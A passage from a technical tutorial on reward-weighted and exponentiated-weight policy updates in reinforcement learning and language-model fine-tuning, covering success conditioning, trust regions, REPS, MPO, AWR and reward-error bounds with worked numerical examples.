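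The two differ mainly in how they explore. The older method adds independent noise to the action at every time step. The robot's inertia averages out this noise, so it barely changes the movement, but it strains the machine and makes the updates noisy. PoWER instead perturbs the parameters of the movement, which produces smooth variations. It also reuses earlier trials and discards all but the best, so exploration may not account for the whole difference in results. Still, the result illustrates that weighting can only favour behaviours that the sampler produces.

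PoWER also learned Ball-in-a-Cup, a game of swinging a ball on a string and catching it in a cup, on a real arm with seven joints. A human first guided the arm through the movement to produce an initial policy with 217 parameters. This policy missed the cup by several centimetres. The reward was $\exp(-100\,d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the ball and the cup centre when the ball passes the rim on its way down. Without the condition on direction, the robot could have earned nearly full reward by hitting the cup from below. The robot made its first catch after 42 to 45 trials, succeeded regularly after about 75, and no longer missed after 100.

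### The gain from one round

When the refit is exact, we can replace the bound with an equality. Let $\mu=\mathbb{E}_q[r]$ be the sampler's mean reward. The target gives each response probability $q\,r/\mu$, so its mean reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[r]=\sum_y\frac{q(y)\,r(y)}{\mu}\,r(y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[r^2]}{\mu}=\frac{\mu^2+\mathrm{Var}_q(r)}{\mu}=\mu+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_q(r)}{\mu}.$$

One round of exact fitting raises the mean reward by the variance of the reward divided by its mean. For the three programs, $\mu=0.35$ and the variance is $0.275-0.1225=0.1525$. The gain is $0.1525/0.35=0.436$, so the mean rises from 0.35 to 0.786.

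A variance is never negative, so the update never lowers the mean reward, and it leaves the mean unchanged only when all the responses the sampler produces earn the same reward. Ghosh and colleagues derive the formula for whole sequences of actions and use it to explain why nearly deterministic policies learn slowly. For example, if a policy writes the half-working program 99.9% of the time and the fully working one 0.1% of the time, one round raises the mean reward by only 0.0005.

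For any other positive weight $w$ computed from the reward, the same algebra gives a gain of $\mathrm{Cov}_q(r,w)/\mathbb{E}_q[w]$. Any weight that increases with the reward therefore improves the policy when the fit is exact. In the example, weighting by the squared reward gives a target of (0, 0.273, 0.727) and a mean reward of 0.864.

### The zero point of the reward

The gain depends on the zero point of the reward scale because its denominator is the mean reward. Adding 10 to every reward in the example leaves the variance at 0.1525 but raises the mean to 10.35, so the gain drops from 0.436 to 0.015. The target becomes (0.483, 0.304, 0.213), barely different from the sampler, because weights of 10, 10.5 and 11 are nearly equal.

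Splitting the loss shows what the added constant does. With weights $r+c$,

$$-\sum_y q\,(r+c)\log\pi_\theta=-\sum_y q\,r\log\pi_\theta+c\,\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi_\theta)+\text{constant}.$$

The shift adds a penalty of strength $c$ for leaving the sampling policy. Ghosh and colleagues credit this equivalence to earlier work by Le Roux and warn that the penalty may slow convergence. The shift leaves the first expected step from fresh samples unchanged because the penalty is at its minimum when $\pi_\theta=q$, so its gradient there is zero.

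The natural remedy is to subtract the lowest possible reward. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, point out that this requires knowing a lower bound, and a loose one leaves some of the slowdown in place. This is awkward for reward models trained on human comparisons, because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards and leave the zero arbitrary. Subtracting exactly the lowest reward also removes the worst response from the target by giving it zero weight, and exact refitting on the policy's own samples can never bring it back. The loss is harmless if the response is bad, but not if the reward was wrong.

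### Improvement, then projection

Ghosh and colleagues describe this cycle as two operators applied in turn. An improvement operator replaces the policy with its reward-weighted target. A projection operator then finds the policy closest to that target, in forward KL, among those the model can represent. REINFORCE takes only one gradient step of the projection, while EM completes it.

A better target doesn't always produce a better policy, because the projection step can lose more than the improvement step gained. This can't happen when weights are proportional to reward, because the bound above guarantees that even a partial projection raises the mean reward. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the best policy the model can represent is a fixed point of the cycle, so training that reaches it will stay there.

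Other weights can lose this property. Ghosh and colleagues raised the expected return to various powers in a small navigation task, where an agent crosses four rooms to reach a goal and all states share the same parameters. With higher powers, the agent learned faster at first but settled on a worse policy. It kept the early speed and still reached the best policy when they either lowered the power to 1 during training or replaced the forward KL in the projection with a divergence matched to the power.

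When rewards are random, transforming them can change which policy is best, even for a model that can represent any policy. Peters and Schaal required their transformation to be strictly monotonic so that the best policy would stay the same. This works if each action has a fixed reward and the policy can put all its probability on one action. Štrupl and colleagues give a counterexample with random rewards. Action A always earns 1, while action B earns 2 a third of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $2/3$, so A is better. If each reward $r$ is replaced by $3^r$, A earns 3 and B averages $11/3$, so B ranks higher.

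We can follow this example through both operators, starting from a policy that picks each action half the time:

| Weight | Mean reward before | Mean over the reweighted samples | Mean after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 0.833 | 1.400 | 0.867 |
| $3^r$ | 0.833 | 1.350 | 0.817 |

Both weights appear to produce a large improvement because they favour the samples in which B happened to give a high reward. Most of this improvement disappears when the policy is refitted, because a policy can choose the action but not the reward that follows. Under the raw reward, the refitted policy picks A 60% of the time and does slightly better than before. Under $3^r$, it picks A only 45% of the time and does worse.

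Raw rewards are safe to use as weights when an action's reward varies, because the average weight of an action's samples is its average reward. The one-step formula then holds with that average in place of $r$. A nonlinear transformation is safe only after averaging. Applying it to individual rewards can favor an action for having unpredictable rewards.

### Imitating successes

When rewards are 0 or 1, weighting by reward means training only on the successes. Many methods for language models do this under different names. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls them all success conditioning, because the target is the sampler's own behaviour given that it succeeded. These methods include fine-tuning on filtered samples, now a core part of preparing large language models, and a stage in the training of DeepSeek-R1.

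Graded rewards between 0 and 1 fit the same scheme. Russo's reduction labels each sample a success with probability equal to its reward, so a program that passes half the tests would stay in the training data half the time. On average, this gives the same target as weighting by the reward.

If the checker always gives the same verdict on the same response, the reward has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$, so the one-step formula gives a gain of $1-p$. Exact fitting therefore raises the pass rate from any positive value to 1 in one step.

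Real training gains much less per round. Zelikman and colleagues used STaR to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to add numbers of up to five digits. It reached 89.5% overall accuracy after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 problems to give the answer without showing its reasoning. On a test of common-sense questions, STaR scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times larger. The target contains only successes, so each round falls short of perfection because of the finite number of samples, the shared parameters, and the need to generalize to new problems.

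When a prompt has no successes, all its samples have zero weight, so it has no target and contributes nothing to the loss. Zelikman and colleagues found that, for this reason, the loop eventually stops solving new problems without hints. In the addition task, GPT-J began with under 1% accuracy on two-digit sums, and hints made the early rounds much faster. But in preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data*, hints led to many more solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which a check of the final answer can't detect.

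ReST-EM, the method in *Beyond Human Data*, uses no hints and samples many solutions per problem. Google's PaLM 2 models improved more when trained on their own correct solutions than on human-written ones, in both competition mathematics and programming, and larger models gained more. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, probably because the models overfitted the small sets of training problems (7,500 in mathematics and 2,342 in programming). The original ReST works with graded rewards and refits several times on each batch, raising the cutoff each time. For the three programs, raising it above 0.5 leaves only the fully working one in the target. ReST-EM's rewards are either 0 or 1, so every cutoff between them selects the same samples, and it needs only one refit per batch.

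*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) selects by rank. It draws $K$ responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, fine-tunes on it and repeats. The target is the distribution of the best of $K$ samples. With the first sampler and $K=4$, the failing program is best only if all four samples fail, which has probability $0.5^4=0.0625$. The full target is (0.063, 0.347, 0.590), with a mean reward of 0.764. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the target unchanged because the order of the rewards stays the same. RAFT therefore avoids the zero-point problem, and $K$ controls how selective the target is.

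Dong and colleagues also suggest that ranking makes RAFT more robust to noise in the reward. That is plausible for a few extreme scores, which can't dominate the update when every selected response counts once. But ranking doesn't protect against errors that change the order. The top-ranked of many samples is the one most likely to be there because of a reward model error, and a larger $K$ makes such an error more likely.

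RAFT with 0-or-1 rewards differs from the method in *Beyond Human Data* on hard prompts, although the paper describes it as an instance of that method. RAFT keeps one response per prompt even if all $K$ samples are wrong. At a pass rate of 0.05 and $K=4$, all four samples are wrong 81% of the time, and RAFT then trains on a wrong response. Dropping prompts with no correct sample removes these responses and makes the two methods' targets the same.

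### Success conditioning as a trust region

Imitating successes looks like a heuristic, and Russo asks what optimisation problem it solves. The answer is a trust-region problem, which means maximising the improvement while keeping the policy within a set distance of the sampler. The distance is the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi,q)=\sum_y q(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}-1\right)^2.$$

For a single action, the proof follows from writing the new policy as $\pi=q\,(1+h)$, where $h$ is the relative change in each probability and averages to zero under $q$. The gain in mean reward is $\mathbb{E}_q[h\,(r-\mu)]$, and the chi-squared divergence is $\mathbb{E}_q[h^2]$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain for a given divergence is largest when $h$ is a positive multiple of $r-\mu$. The reward-weighted target has $h=(r-\mu)/\mu$, so no other policy at the same divergence from the sampler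 has a higher mean reward.

Substituting this $h$ also gives the size of the step:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[r]-\mu}{\mu}=\chi^2(\tilde\pi,q)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_q(r)}{\mu^2}.$$

The relative improvement equals both the amount by which the policy changes and the relative spread of the rewards. For the three programs, all three quantities are 1.245, and $0.35\times1.245$ is the gain of 0.436 found earlier. Russo calls the spread the action-influence and proves that the equality holds at every state of a multi-step problem. In that setting, the improvement is the advantage of changing the choice in that state alone. Changing the policy in every state improves the success rate from each state by at least that much.

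Imitating successes may improve a policy only slightly in each round. Suppose a two-armed bandit has one arm that succeeds with probability 0.495 and another that succeeds with probability 0.505, and the initial policy pulls each half the time. The first arm produces 49.5% of the successes and the second produces 50.5%, so the new policy pulls the arms with those probabilities. Its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always pulling the better arm would give 0.505, so the update closes 1% of the gap. Raising the probability of pulling the better arm to 99% would take about 230 rounds of exact updates.

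Russo describes success conditioning as conservative because, when it fails, it hardly changes the policy. Its steps can still be large. For a prompt with a reliable checker and pass rate $p$, the chi-squared distance between the old and new policies is $(1-p)/p$, which is 2.3 at a pass rate of 0.3 and 99 at a pass rate of 0.01.

The chi-squared limit makes success conditioning conservative about raising the probability of rare actions, but does little to preserve variety. Suppose the sampler picks some action once in 10,000 times, and we allow a divergence of 1. Under the chi-squared limit, the new policy can pick that action up to about 1% of the time. Under the same limit on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,q)$, it can pick it up to about 15.5% of the time. The chi-squared limit allows the policy to drop common actions much more easily. If the sampler's probabilities are (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), putting everything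 on the first action gives a chi-squared divergence of only 1.04, while putting everything on the third gives 49. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard method, instead limits $\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi)$, which is infinite if the policy drops any action the sampler takes.

The identity suggests a way to check for improvement after fine-tuning on successes, which is to measure how much the model has changed on the existing samples. This requires no new generation or scoring. A very small change means the model has hardly improved. A large change is less reliable evidence of improvement, because the identity holds for an exact fit and a model that has overfitted its data will also have changed. Russo leaves open how well the measure works in large-scale training.

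Russo also defends taking many steps on the same samples. If the aim is to reach the original sampler's target rather than follow the current model's policy gradient, the samples remain valid as the model changes, and the steps need no importance ratios.

### Luck and thresholds

Success conditioning copies the choices made in successful runs, some of which succeeded through luck. In a random environment, successful runs pass through fortunate states more often than the new policy will. Exact success conditioning still can't lower the success rate, but the mismatch matters when the policy is fitted imperfectly. Russo bounds the resulting error in the success rate by $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is the excess imitation loss summed over a run and $M$ is the largest factor by which successful runs visit a state more often than the exact success-conditioned policy would.

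When a language model writes text, the text so far and the next token fully determine the next state, so $M=1$. Even then, the bound guarantees a pass rate within 10 percentage points of the target's only if the excess loss is at most 0.02 per response, or 0.00002 per token for a response of 1,000 tokens.

Luck is more harmful when engineers define success by a threshold, such as keeping only runs that score above 0.9. A threshold is a nonlinear transformation of single outcomes, like $3^r$ in the two-action example. Russo proves that the gain from a substitute criterion, relative to the gain from the true reward, is the product of two factors. The first is the spread of the actions' average scores relative to their mean under the substitute, divided by the same quantity under the true reward. The second is the correlation between the actions' average scores under the two criteria.

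Russo illustrates the trade-off with 100 arms that the sampler pulls equally often. One arm reliably pays about 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but their payoffs are volatile and cluster near 0 and 1. If all 99 have the middle shape in Russo's range, the numbers are easy to work out:

| Criterion | Chance that the good arm qualifies | Chance that a volatile arm qualifies | Mean reward after one round |
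|---|---|---|---|
| Success with probability equal to the payoff | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.5071 |
| Payoff above 0.8 | 0.917 | 0.295 | 0.5122 |
| Payoff above 0.99 | 0.015 | 0.064 | 0.5010 |

The mean reward starts at 0.504. Training with a threshold of 0.8 raises it 2.6 times as much as training with the true reward, because the good arm's reward nearly always exceeds 0.8 and the other arms' rewards mostly don't. A threshold of 0.99 makes the policy worse than the sampler, because the good arm almost never gives a reward that high, while the volatile arms sometimes do.

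Raising the cutoff is therefore risky when the same response can receive different scores. If each response has a fixed score and the fit is exact, a higher cutoff can only help, because the weight it gives a response never decreases as the reward rises. This guarantee no longer holds for language models when their results depend on search tools, other models or inconsistent human raters.

*Don't lie to your friends* (2025) addresses this problem in training a group of language models that can either answer a question directly or search for information first. If a model guesses correctly, ordinary ReST would train it to guess. The paper's version first looks for sequences of actions that reliably lead to good rewards, then picks the best run that follows such a sequence as a training example.

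## Exponentiated weights and the penalty for moving away

Weighting by reward keeps the new policy near the sampler only implicitly, through the chi-squared limit that Russo identified. Many methods instead use an explicit penalty, maximising expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference policy. Exponentiated weights come from the exact optimum of this objective.

### The optimum and the cost of missing it

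Take a single prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. The objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Define the candidate optimum and its normalising constant as

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta).$$

Taking the logarithm of the first definition and rearranging gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. When we substitute this for the reward in $J_\beta$, the reference policy cancels:

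$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum, with score $\beta\log Z$, and any other policy scores lower by exactly $\beta$ times its reverse KL to $\pi^*$. Shu and colleagues call this the value identity, and it gives the 0.104 shortfall computed earlier for the raw-reward target.

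For the three programs at $\beta=0.5$, with the first sampler as the reference, $\beta\log Z$ is the 0.514 found earlier. The reference policy incurs no penalty, so it scores its mean reward, 0.35. This is 0.164 below the maximum, which is $\beta$ times its KL of 0.327 to the optimal policy.

The identity also shows why a perfect pass rate can be too high for this objective. If the reference solves a problem half the time and $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy has a pass rate of 88%. A policy that produces only the correct answers scores 0.063 lower than the optimal policy, because raising the pass rate from 88% to 100% adds more penalty than reward.

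### The two temperature limits

At a very high temperature $\beta$, $r/\beta$ is close to zero for every response, so all the weights approach 1 and the target approaches the reference policy. At a low temperature, small differences in reward matter more. A response whose reward is $g$ below the best has $\exp(-g/\beta)$ times the best response's weight. This ratio vanishes as $\beta$ goes to zero, so only the best responses remain, in the same proportions as under the reference policy. With 0-or-1 rewards, this low-temperature limit is the same as imitating successes, as described in the previous section.

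| $\beta$ | Target for the three programs | Mean reward | KL(target, reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | (0.500, 0.300, 0.200) | 0.350 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.412, 0.317, 0.271) | 0.430 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | 0.675 | 0.323 |
| 0.1 | (0.0001, 0.010, 0.990) | 0.995 | 1.548 |
| Near zero | (0, 0, 1) | 1.000 | 1.609 |

Lowering the temperature $\beta$ never reduces the mean reward under the target distribution. As $1/\beta$ increases, the mean reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current target, so lowering $\beta$ further raises it very little once the target's responses all have about the same reward.

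Only the ratio $r/\beta$ affects the weights. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, notes that the temperature could instead be absorbed into the reward. The effect of a given $\beta$ therefore depends on the reward scale, and the same value can produce mild weighting with one reward model and extreme weighting with another.

### Choosing a distance instead of a temperature

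One way to avoid the scale problem is to limit how far the policy may move and let that limit determine the temperature. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) introduced this approach in *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (REPS) to address what they call optimisation bias. An update based only on returns can abandon a whole region of states because the few actions tried there happened to be bad, and it can stop exploring too soon. REPS therefore maximises expected reward subject to a limit on the KL divergence from the observed data.

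In the one-step case, let the limit be $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,q)\le\delta$. The value identity, with $q$ as the reference, bounds the reward of every policy that obeys the limit, whatever the temperature:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\;\le\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,q)+\beta\log Z\;\le\;\beta\delta+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_q\big[\exp(r/\beta)\big]=g(\beta).$$

The function $g$ is the dual of the constrained problem. Its derivative is $\delta-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta,q)$, where $\pi^*_\beta$ is the exponentiated target at temperature $\beta$. At the minimum of $g$ the derivative is zero, so the target's KL divergence from $q$ is exactly the limit $\delta$. Both inequalities are then equalities, and no policy within the limit has a higher reward. Finding the temperature therefore means minimising a convex function of one variable, using the rewards already collected.

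For the three programs, a limit of 0.1 gives a temperature of about 0.92 and a mean reward of 0.53. A limit of 1 gives a temperature of 0.23 and a mean reward of 0.90. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the temperature by ten and leaves the target unchanged. If the limit exceeds 1.609, even the policy that always writes the fully working program satisfies it, and the temperature falls to zero.

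*Learning Active Task-Oriented Exploration Policies for Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2020) uses this one-step version with a limit of 1. The method samples parameters from a Gaussian, computes the temperature from their rewards, and calculates the new mean and covariance from the weighted samples.

The full method of Peters and colleagues also handles sequences of actions, where changing the policy changes which states the agent visits. They limit the KL of the joint distribution of states and actions, and require the new state distribution to be consistent with the environment. The multipliers for that requirement act as a value function, an estimate of how good each state is. The weight exponentiates the reward plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current one, instead of the reward alone. Solving the same dual problem gives both the value function and the temperature.

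REPS learned faster than ordinary and natural policy gradients on three small test problems. In simulated table tennis, it learned to choose among prepared strokes, and its final success rate depended heavily on the starting policy. It converged prematurely at about 39% when it started from a success rate of about 24%, but reached up to 59% with a better starting policy.

The weights are exponential because distance is measured by KL divergence. *Entropic Regularization of Markov Decision Processes* (2019) solves the same problem for a broad class of divergences. With chi-squared divergence, the optimal weight is linear in the reward as long as the weight stays positive, by Russo's argument.

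### Learned action values

REPS gets one return for each action the agent takes, so comparing several actions in one state means visiting that state several times. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, avoid this by learning an action-value function $Q(x,y)$, the expected total reward from taking action $y$ in state $x$ and following the current policy afterwards. They train it on stored experience, including experience from older policies. The method, MPO, then repeats two steps:

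1. **Reweight.** Take states from storage, draw several new actions in each from the current policy, and give each action the weight $\exp(Q/\beta)$. The REPS dual, averaged over states, sets $\beta$.
2. **Refit.** Fit the policy to the weighted actions by maximum likelihood, with a second KL limit on how far it may move from the previous policy.

Because $Q$ scores the new actions, the comparison needs no further interaction with the environment. The states come from stored data, but the actions are sampled from the current policy, which is also the reference policy, so the weights need no correction factor. The second limit protects against overfitting. The reweighted target is represented by only a few weighted actions per state, and without the limit a neural network could fit just those actions.

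Abdolmaleki and colleagues chose a hard limit on the KL because the reward and the KL have no natural common scale, so a fixed penalty is difficult to tune. They used nearly the same settings on every task, including a simulated humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom, and report that MPO often learned ten times faster than the best methods of the time. A year later, Peng and colleagues wanted to include MPO in their comparison but could neither find nor write an implementation that matched those results. A later variant, *V-MPO* (2019), collects fresh samples from the current policy and exponentiates advantages, but still chooses the temperature through a dual problem.

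### Regression from a replay buffer

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), from Peng and colleagues, removes most of this machinery. It keeps a replay buffer, a store of recent experience, and repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and add the results to the buffer.
2. Fit a value function $V(x)$ to the returns in the buffer by ordinary regression.
3. Fit the policy to the buffer's actions by weighted likelihood, with weights $\exp((R-V(x))/\beta)$, where $R$ is the return that followed the action.

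The temperature is a constant. In the main experiments, each round added about 2,000 samples to a buffer of 50,000, then took 200 gradient steps on the value function and 1,000 on the policy. The derivation uses the same constrained problem as before, with the mixture of policies in the buffer as the reference. It measures improvement on the states the old policies visited, an approximation that holds only while the new policy stays close to the old ones.

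The average final returns over five runs on standard simulated control tasks were:

| Task | PPO | SAC | Reward-weighted regression | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,161 | 5,909 | 181 | 5,067 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,920 | 9,297 | 1,400 | 9,136 |
| Hopper | 1,391 | 2,769 | 605 | 3,405 |
| Humanoid | 695 | 8,048 | 509 | 4,996 |
| LunarLander | 121 | – | 185 | 229 |
| Walker2d | 2,617 | 5,805 | 406 | 5,813 |

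PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, and SAC (soft actor-critic) is a more complex method built on learned action values. AWR needed more samples than SAC, roughly matched its final returns on three of the five tasks they shared, and fell well behind on Humanoid. The comparison with reward-weighted regression is more instructive, because its policy update is almost the same as AWR's but it earned less than a fifth of AWR's return on all the walking and running tasks.

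When Peng and colleagues removed AWR's components one at a time, the replay buffer and the baseline mattered most. Estimating returns without the value function was somewhat worse but still workable. They also varied the buffer from 5,000 to 500,000 samples. Small buffers made training unstable, perhaps through overfitting, and large ones made it steadier but slower. Training slows because the buffer is the reference policy in the target, and a large buffer changes slowly, so it keeps the new policy close to old behaviour.

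AWR can also learn from a fixed dataset without acting in the environment, which is called offline reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues gave it a million recorded steps per task from policies trained with SAC, and it matched or beat those policies. SAC itself tends to struggle in this setting because its learned action-value function can badly overrate actions that never appear in the data, and a policy trained to maximise that function will choose them. AWR's weighted likelihood objective raises the probability of recorded actions only.

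AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic), which Nair, Dalal, Gupta and Levine published in 2020, fits recorded actions by weighted likelihood, as AWR does, but takes their advantages from a learned action-value function, as MPO does. It is meant to train on a fixed dataset first and then keep improving through live experience. The exponential form is still used. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) derives its target for a much more flexible kind of policy from the same REPS solution.

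### Shifting the reward

A baseline inside the exponential multiplies all of a prompt's weights by the same factor, so adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the target. If every program's reward goes up by 10, the target at $\beta=0.5$ is still (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), whereas the same shift moved the raw-reward target almost back to the sampler's distribution. Exponentiated weights therefore suit reward models trained on human comparisons, because those models' rewards have an arbitrary zero point.

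What a baseline $b(x)$ does change is the prompt's mean weight, which becomes $\exp(-b(x)/\beta)\,Z(x)$. Here are the results for the two earlier samplers, treated as one model on an easier and a harder prompt:

| Baseline | Easier prompt | Harder prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.79 | 1.22 |
| Mean reward | 1.39 | 1.09 |
| $\beta\log Z(x)$ | 1 | 1 |

AWR uses the mean reward as the baseline. By Jensen's inequality, the mean weight is then at least 1, and it equals 1 only when every response earns the same reward. States where the choice of action doesn't affect the return therefore get the least weight. The baseline $\beta\log Z(x)$ gives all prompts equal weight, and Shu and colleagues use an estimate of it in BOLT.

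Shu and colleagues also compared BOLT with raw-reward weights on samples from the same reference policy, the 8-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-8B. BOLT scored 90.7% on grade-school mathematics problems and 62.0% on competition problems, compared with 89.2% and 58.4% for raw rewards. They attribute the gap to the change of target. But raw 0-or-1 rewards also weight each prompt by its pass rate, while BOLT weights prompts equally, and each figure comes from a single run, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the gain came from the exponential.

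### When the model cannot represent the target

The value identity measures a policy's loss by reverse KL, but weighted likelihood minimises forward KL. The two objectives may lead to different policies when the model can't match $\pi^*$.

For example, suppose a program must use the same variable name, *a* or *b*, in two places, and the model has to choose the two names independently. The reward is 1 if the names match and 0 otherwise, the reference policy picks each name at random, and $\beta=0.25$.

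| Policy | Chance of *a* in each place | Mean reward | KL from reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-KL fit | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Reverse-KL fit | 0.979 (or 0.021) | 0.959 | 1.18 | 0.663 |
| Optimum without the restriction | 0.5, but nearly always matching | 0.982 | 0.60 | 0.831 |

The target contains *aa* and *bb* equally often, so each name appears in each position half the time. Even with perfect weights and unlimited data, weighted likelihood matches those frequencies and returns exactly the reference policy. Directly maximising the penalised reward settles on one name and gets most of the available gain.

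A language model generates the second name after the first, so it can represent this target, but shared parameters and early stopping still keep it from matching every target. In an example from Shu and colleagues, the target gives an action a probability of $e^{-100}$ and the fitted policy gives it 10%. The forward KL is only about 0.1, but the reverse KL is 9.7. The training loss therefore stays small even though the policy takes a disastrous action one time in ten. They prove that a small forward KL guarantees a small loss of value when the policy and target are close enough at every response. With rewards between 0 and 1, their argument for this guarantee requires a temperature of at least 1.44, much higher than the temperatures at which the three-program target changes substantially.

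Reward-augmented maximum likelihood, which Norouzi and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses forward KL by design to fit the model to a target proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, with a uniform reference. When the reward measures similarity to a known correct output, as in translation, one can sample directly from the target, so the model doesn't have to generate anything during training. Nachum, Norouzi and Schuurmans (2016), in *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-Appreciated Rewards*, show that policy-gradient training with an entropy bonus has the same optimum but approaches it through reverse KL, and can miss some of the target's peaks.

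They wanted to use forward KL where no correct output is available, so they sampled from the policy and weighted each response by $\exp(r/\beta)/\pi_\theta$, the correction factor derived earlier for a uniform reference. This often failed on its own because the policy is far from the target early in training, and a few samples carry almost all the weight. Adding the ordinary expected reward to the objective made it work. The combined method learned to add long numbers from a right-or-wrong signal, and in two of five runs it was still correct on 2,000-digit numbers after training on at most 33 digits. The result supports using the two KL directions together more than using forward KL alone.

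### A preference for gambles

A second bias appears when the same action can earn different rewards. The correct weight is the exponential of the action's mean reward, but a method that exponentiates each sampled reward gives the action the mean of the exponentials, which is larger. The $3^r$ example in the previous section had this bias, since $3^r$ is exponentiation at a temperature of 0.91.

With $\beta=0.2$, suppose a safe action always earns 0.5 and a risky action earns 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The risky action has a lower mean reward, 0.4, but its mean weight is $0.6\times1+0.4\times e^{5}=60$, compared with $e^{2.5}=12.2$ for the safe action. If the sampler picks each action half the time, the target picks the risky action 83% of the time, and the mean reward falls from 0.45 to 0.417. Exponentiating each action's mean reward instead gives the risky action a probability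 of 38% and raises the mean reward to 0.462.

In effect, the method values an action at $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(R/\beta)]$, where $R$ is its random reward. When the temperature $\beta$ is high, this is close to the mean plus the variance divided by $2\beta$. At $\beta=0.2$, the gamble's value is 0.82, more than double its mean, and even an 8% chance of earning 1 would beat the safe action. The original gamble beats the safe action at any temperature below 1.23.

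Repeated training doesn't correct the error. The lower bound from the previous section still holds with $\exp(r/\beta)$ in place of the reward. Each refit on fresh samples therefore raises the mean of $\exp(r/\beta)$, but the mean reward can fall.

Levine's review of control as inference describes the same effect in planning. There, the probability that a step counts as optimal is $\exp(r)$, and the agent works out which actions it would probably have taken given that every step was optimal. When the environment is random, the value of an action becomes its reward plus $\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(V)]$, where $V$ is the value of the next state. One very good outcome can dominate this average even if the likely outcomes are terrible, and Levine calls the result risk-seeking. Dividing the gamble's two rewards by the temperature gives next-state values of 5 and 0, for which the formula gives $\log 60$,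 matching the calculation above.

Levine attributes the problem to conditioning on success, which changes the inferred behaviour of the environment as well as the agent's, as though the agent could influence random outcomes. The solution is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and let only the policy change. The formula then uses the ordinary expected value of the next state, so it averages over random outcomes before taking the exponential.

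Methods differ in how much this bias affects them. MPO exponentiates a learned average, so it avoids the bias as far as that average is accurate. *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (2019) describes REPS as risk-seeking by construction, because its temperature must be positive. AWR is derived with an expected return in the exponent, but its algorithm uses the return from a single run, partly smoothed by the value function. AWR also caps large weights, which limits the influence of one lucky run. When a deterministic checker scores a language model's answers, each response has a fixed reward and the bias disappears. The bias returns if the scores come from an inconsistent judge, and the remedy is to average several scores for each response before exponentiating.

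### Errors in the reward

Suppose training uses a reward $\tilde r$ that differs from the intended reward $r$ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every response. Each weight then changes by a factor between $e^{-\varepsilon/\beta}$ and $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$. The normalising constant is an average of the weights, so it changes by a factor in the same range. In the worst case the two changes reinforce each other, so

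$$\left|\log\frac{\tilde\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right|\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{\beta}.$$

If each reward is off by at most $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the probability of a response can change by a factor of at most 1.22 at $\beta=0.5$ and 7.4 at $\beta=0.05$. A rare response comes close to this limit if its reward is too high by $\varepsilon$ and every other reward is too low by $\varepsilon$. An error shared by every response to a prompt has no effect.

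The loss of value is easier to bound. For any policy, the penalised objectives built from the two rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so the best policy under the wrong objective loses at most $2\varepsilon$ under the right one. Shu and colleagues derive the same bound, which doesn't depend on the temperature. At low temperatures a small reward error can move a lot of probability, but mainly between responses whose true rewards are nearly equal. This reduces the expected reward only slightly, though it may still make the responses less varied.

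Both bounds depend on the largest error, not the typical one. Suppose a reward model is accurate except for one kind of worthless response, which it scores 1.5 points above everything else. The reference policy writes this response once in a million attempts. At $\beta=0.1$ it has 3.3 million times the weight of any other response, and its probability under the target is 77%. A batch of a few hundred samples would almost certainly not contain it, so in practice the flaw would not show up.

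## What a limited set of samples can support

The targets computed so far assume that we know every probability under the sampling policy. In practice we have $N$ stored responses $y_1,\dots,y_N$ to each prompt, often eight or sixteen, and the weighted likelihood fits the target estimated from them:

$$\hat\pi_N(y)=\frac{\sum_{n:\,y_n=y}w_n}{\sum_{n}w_n}.$$

This distribution can only reweight the responses in the sample.

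### The loss from missing responses

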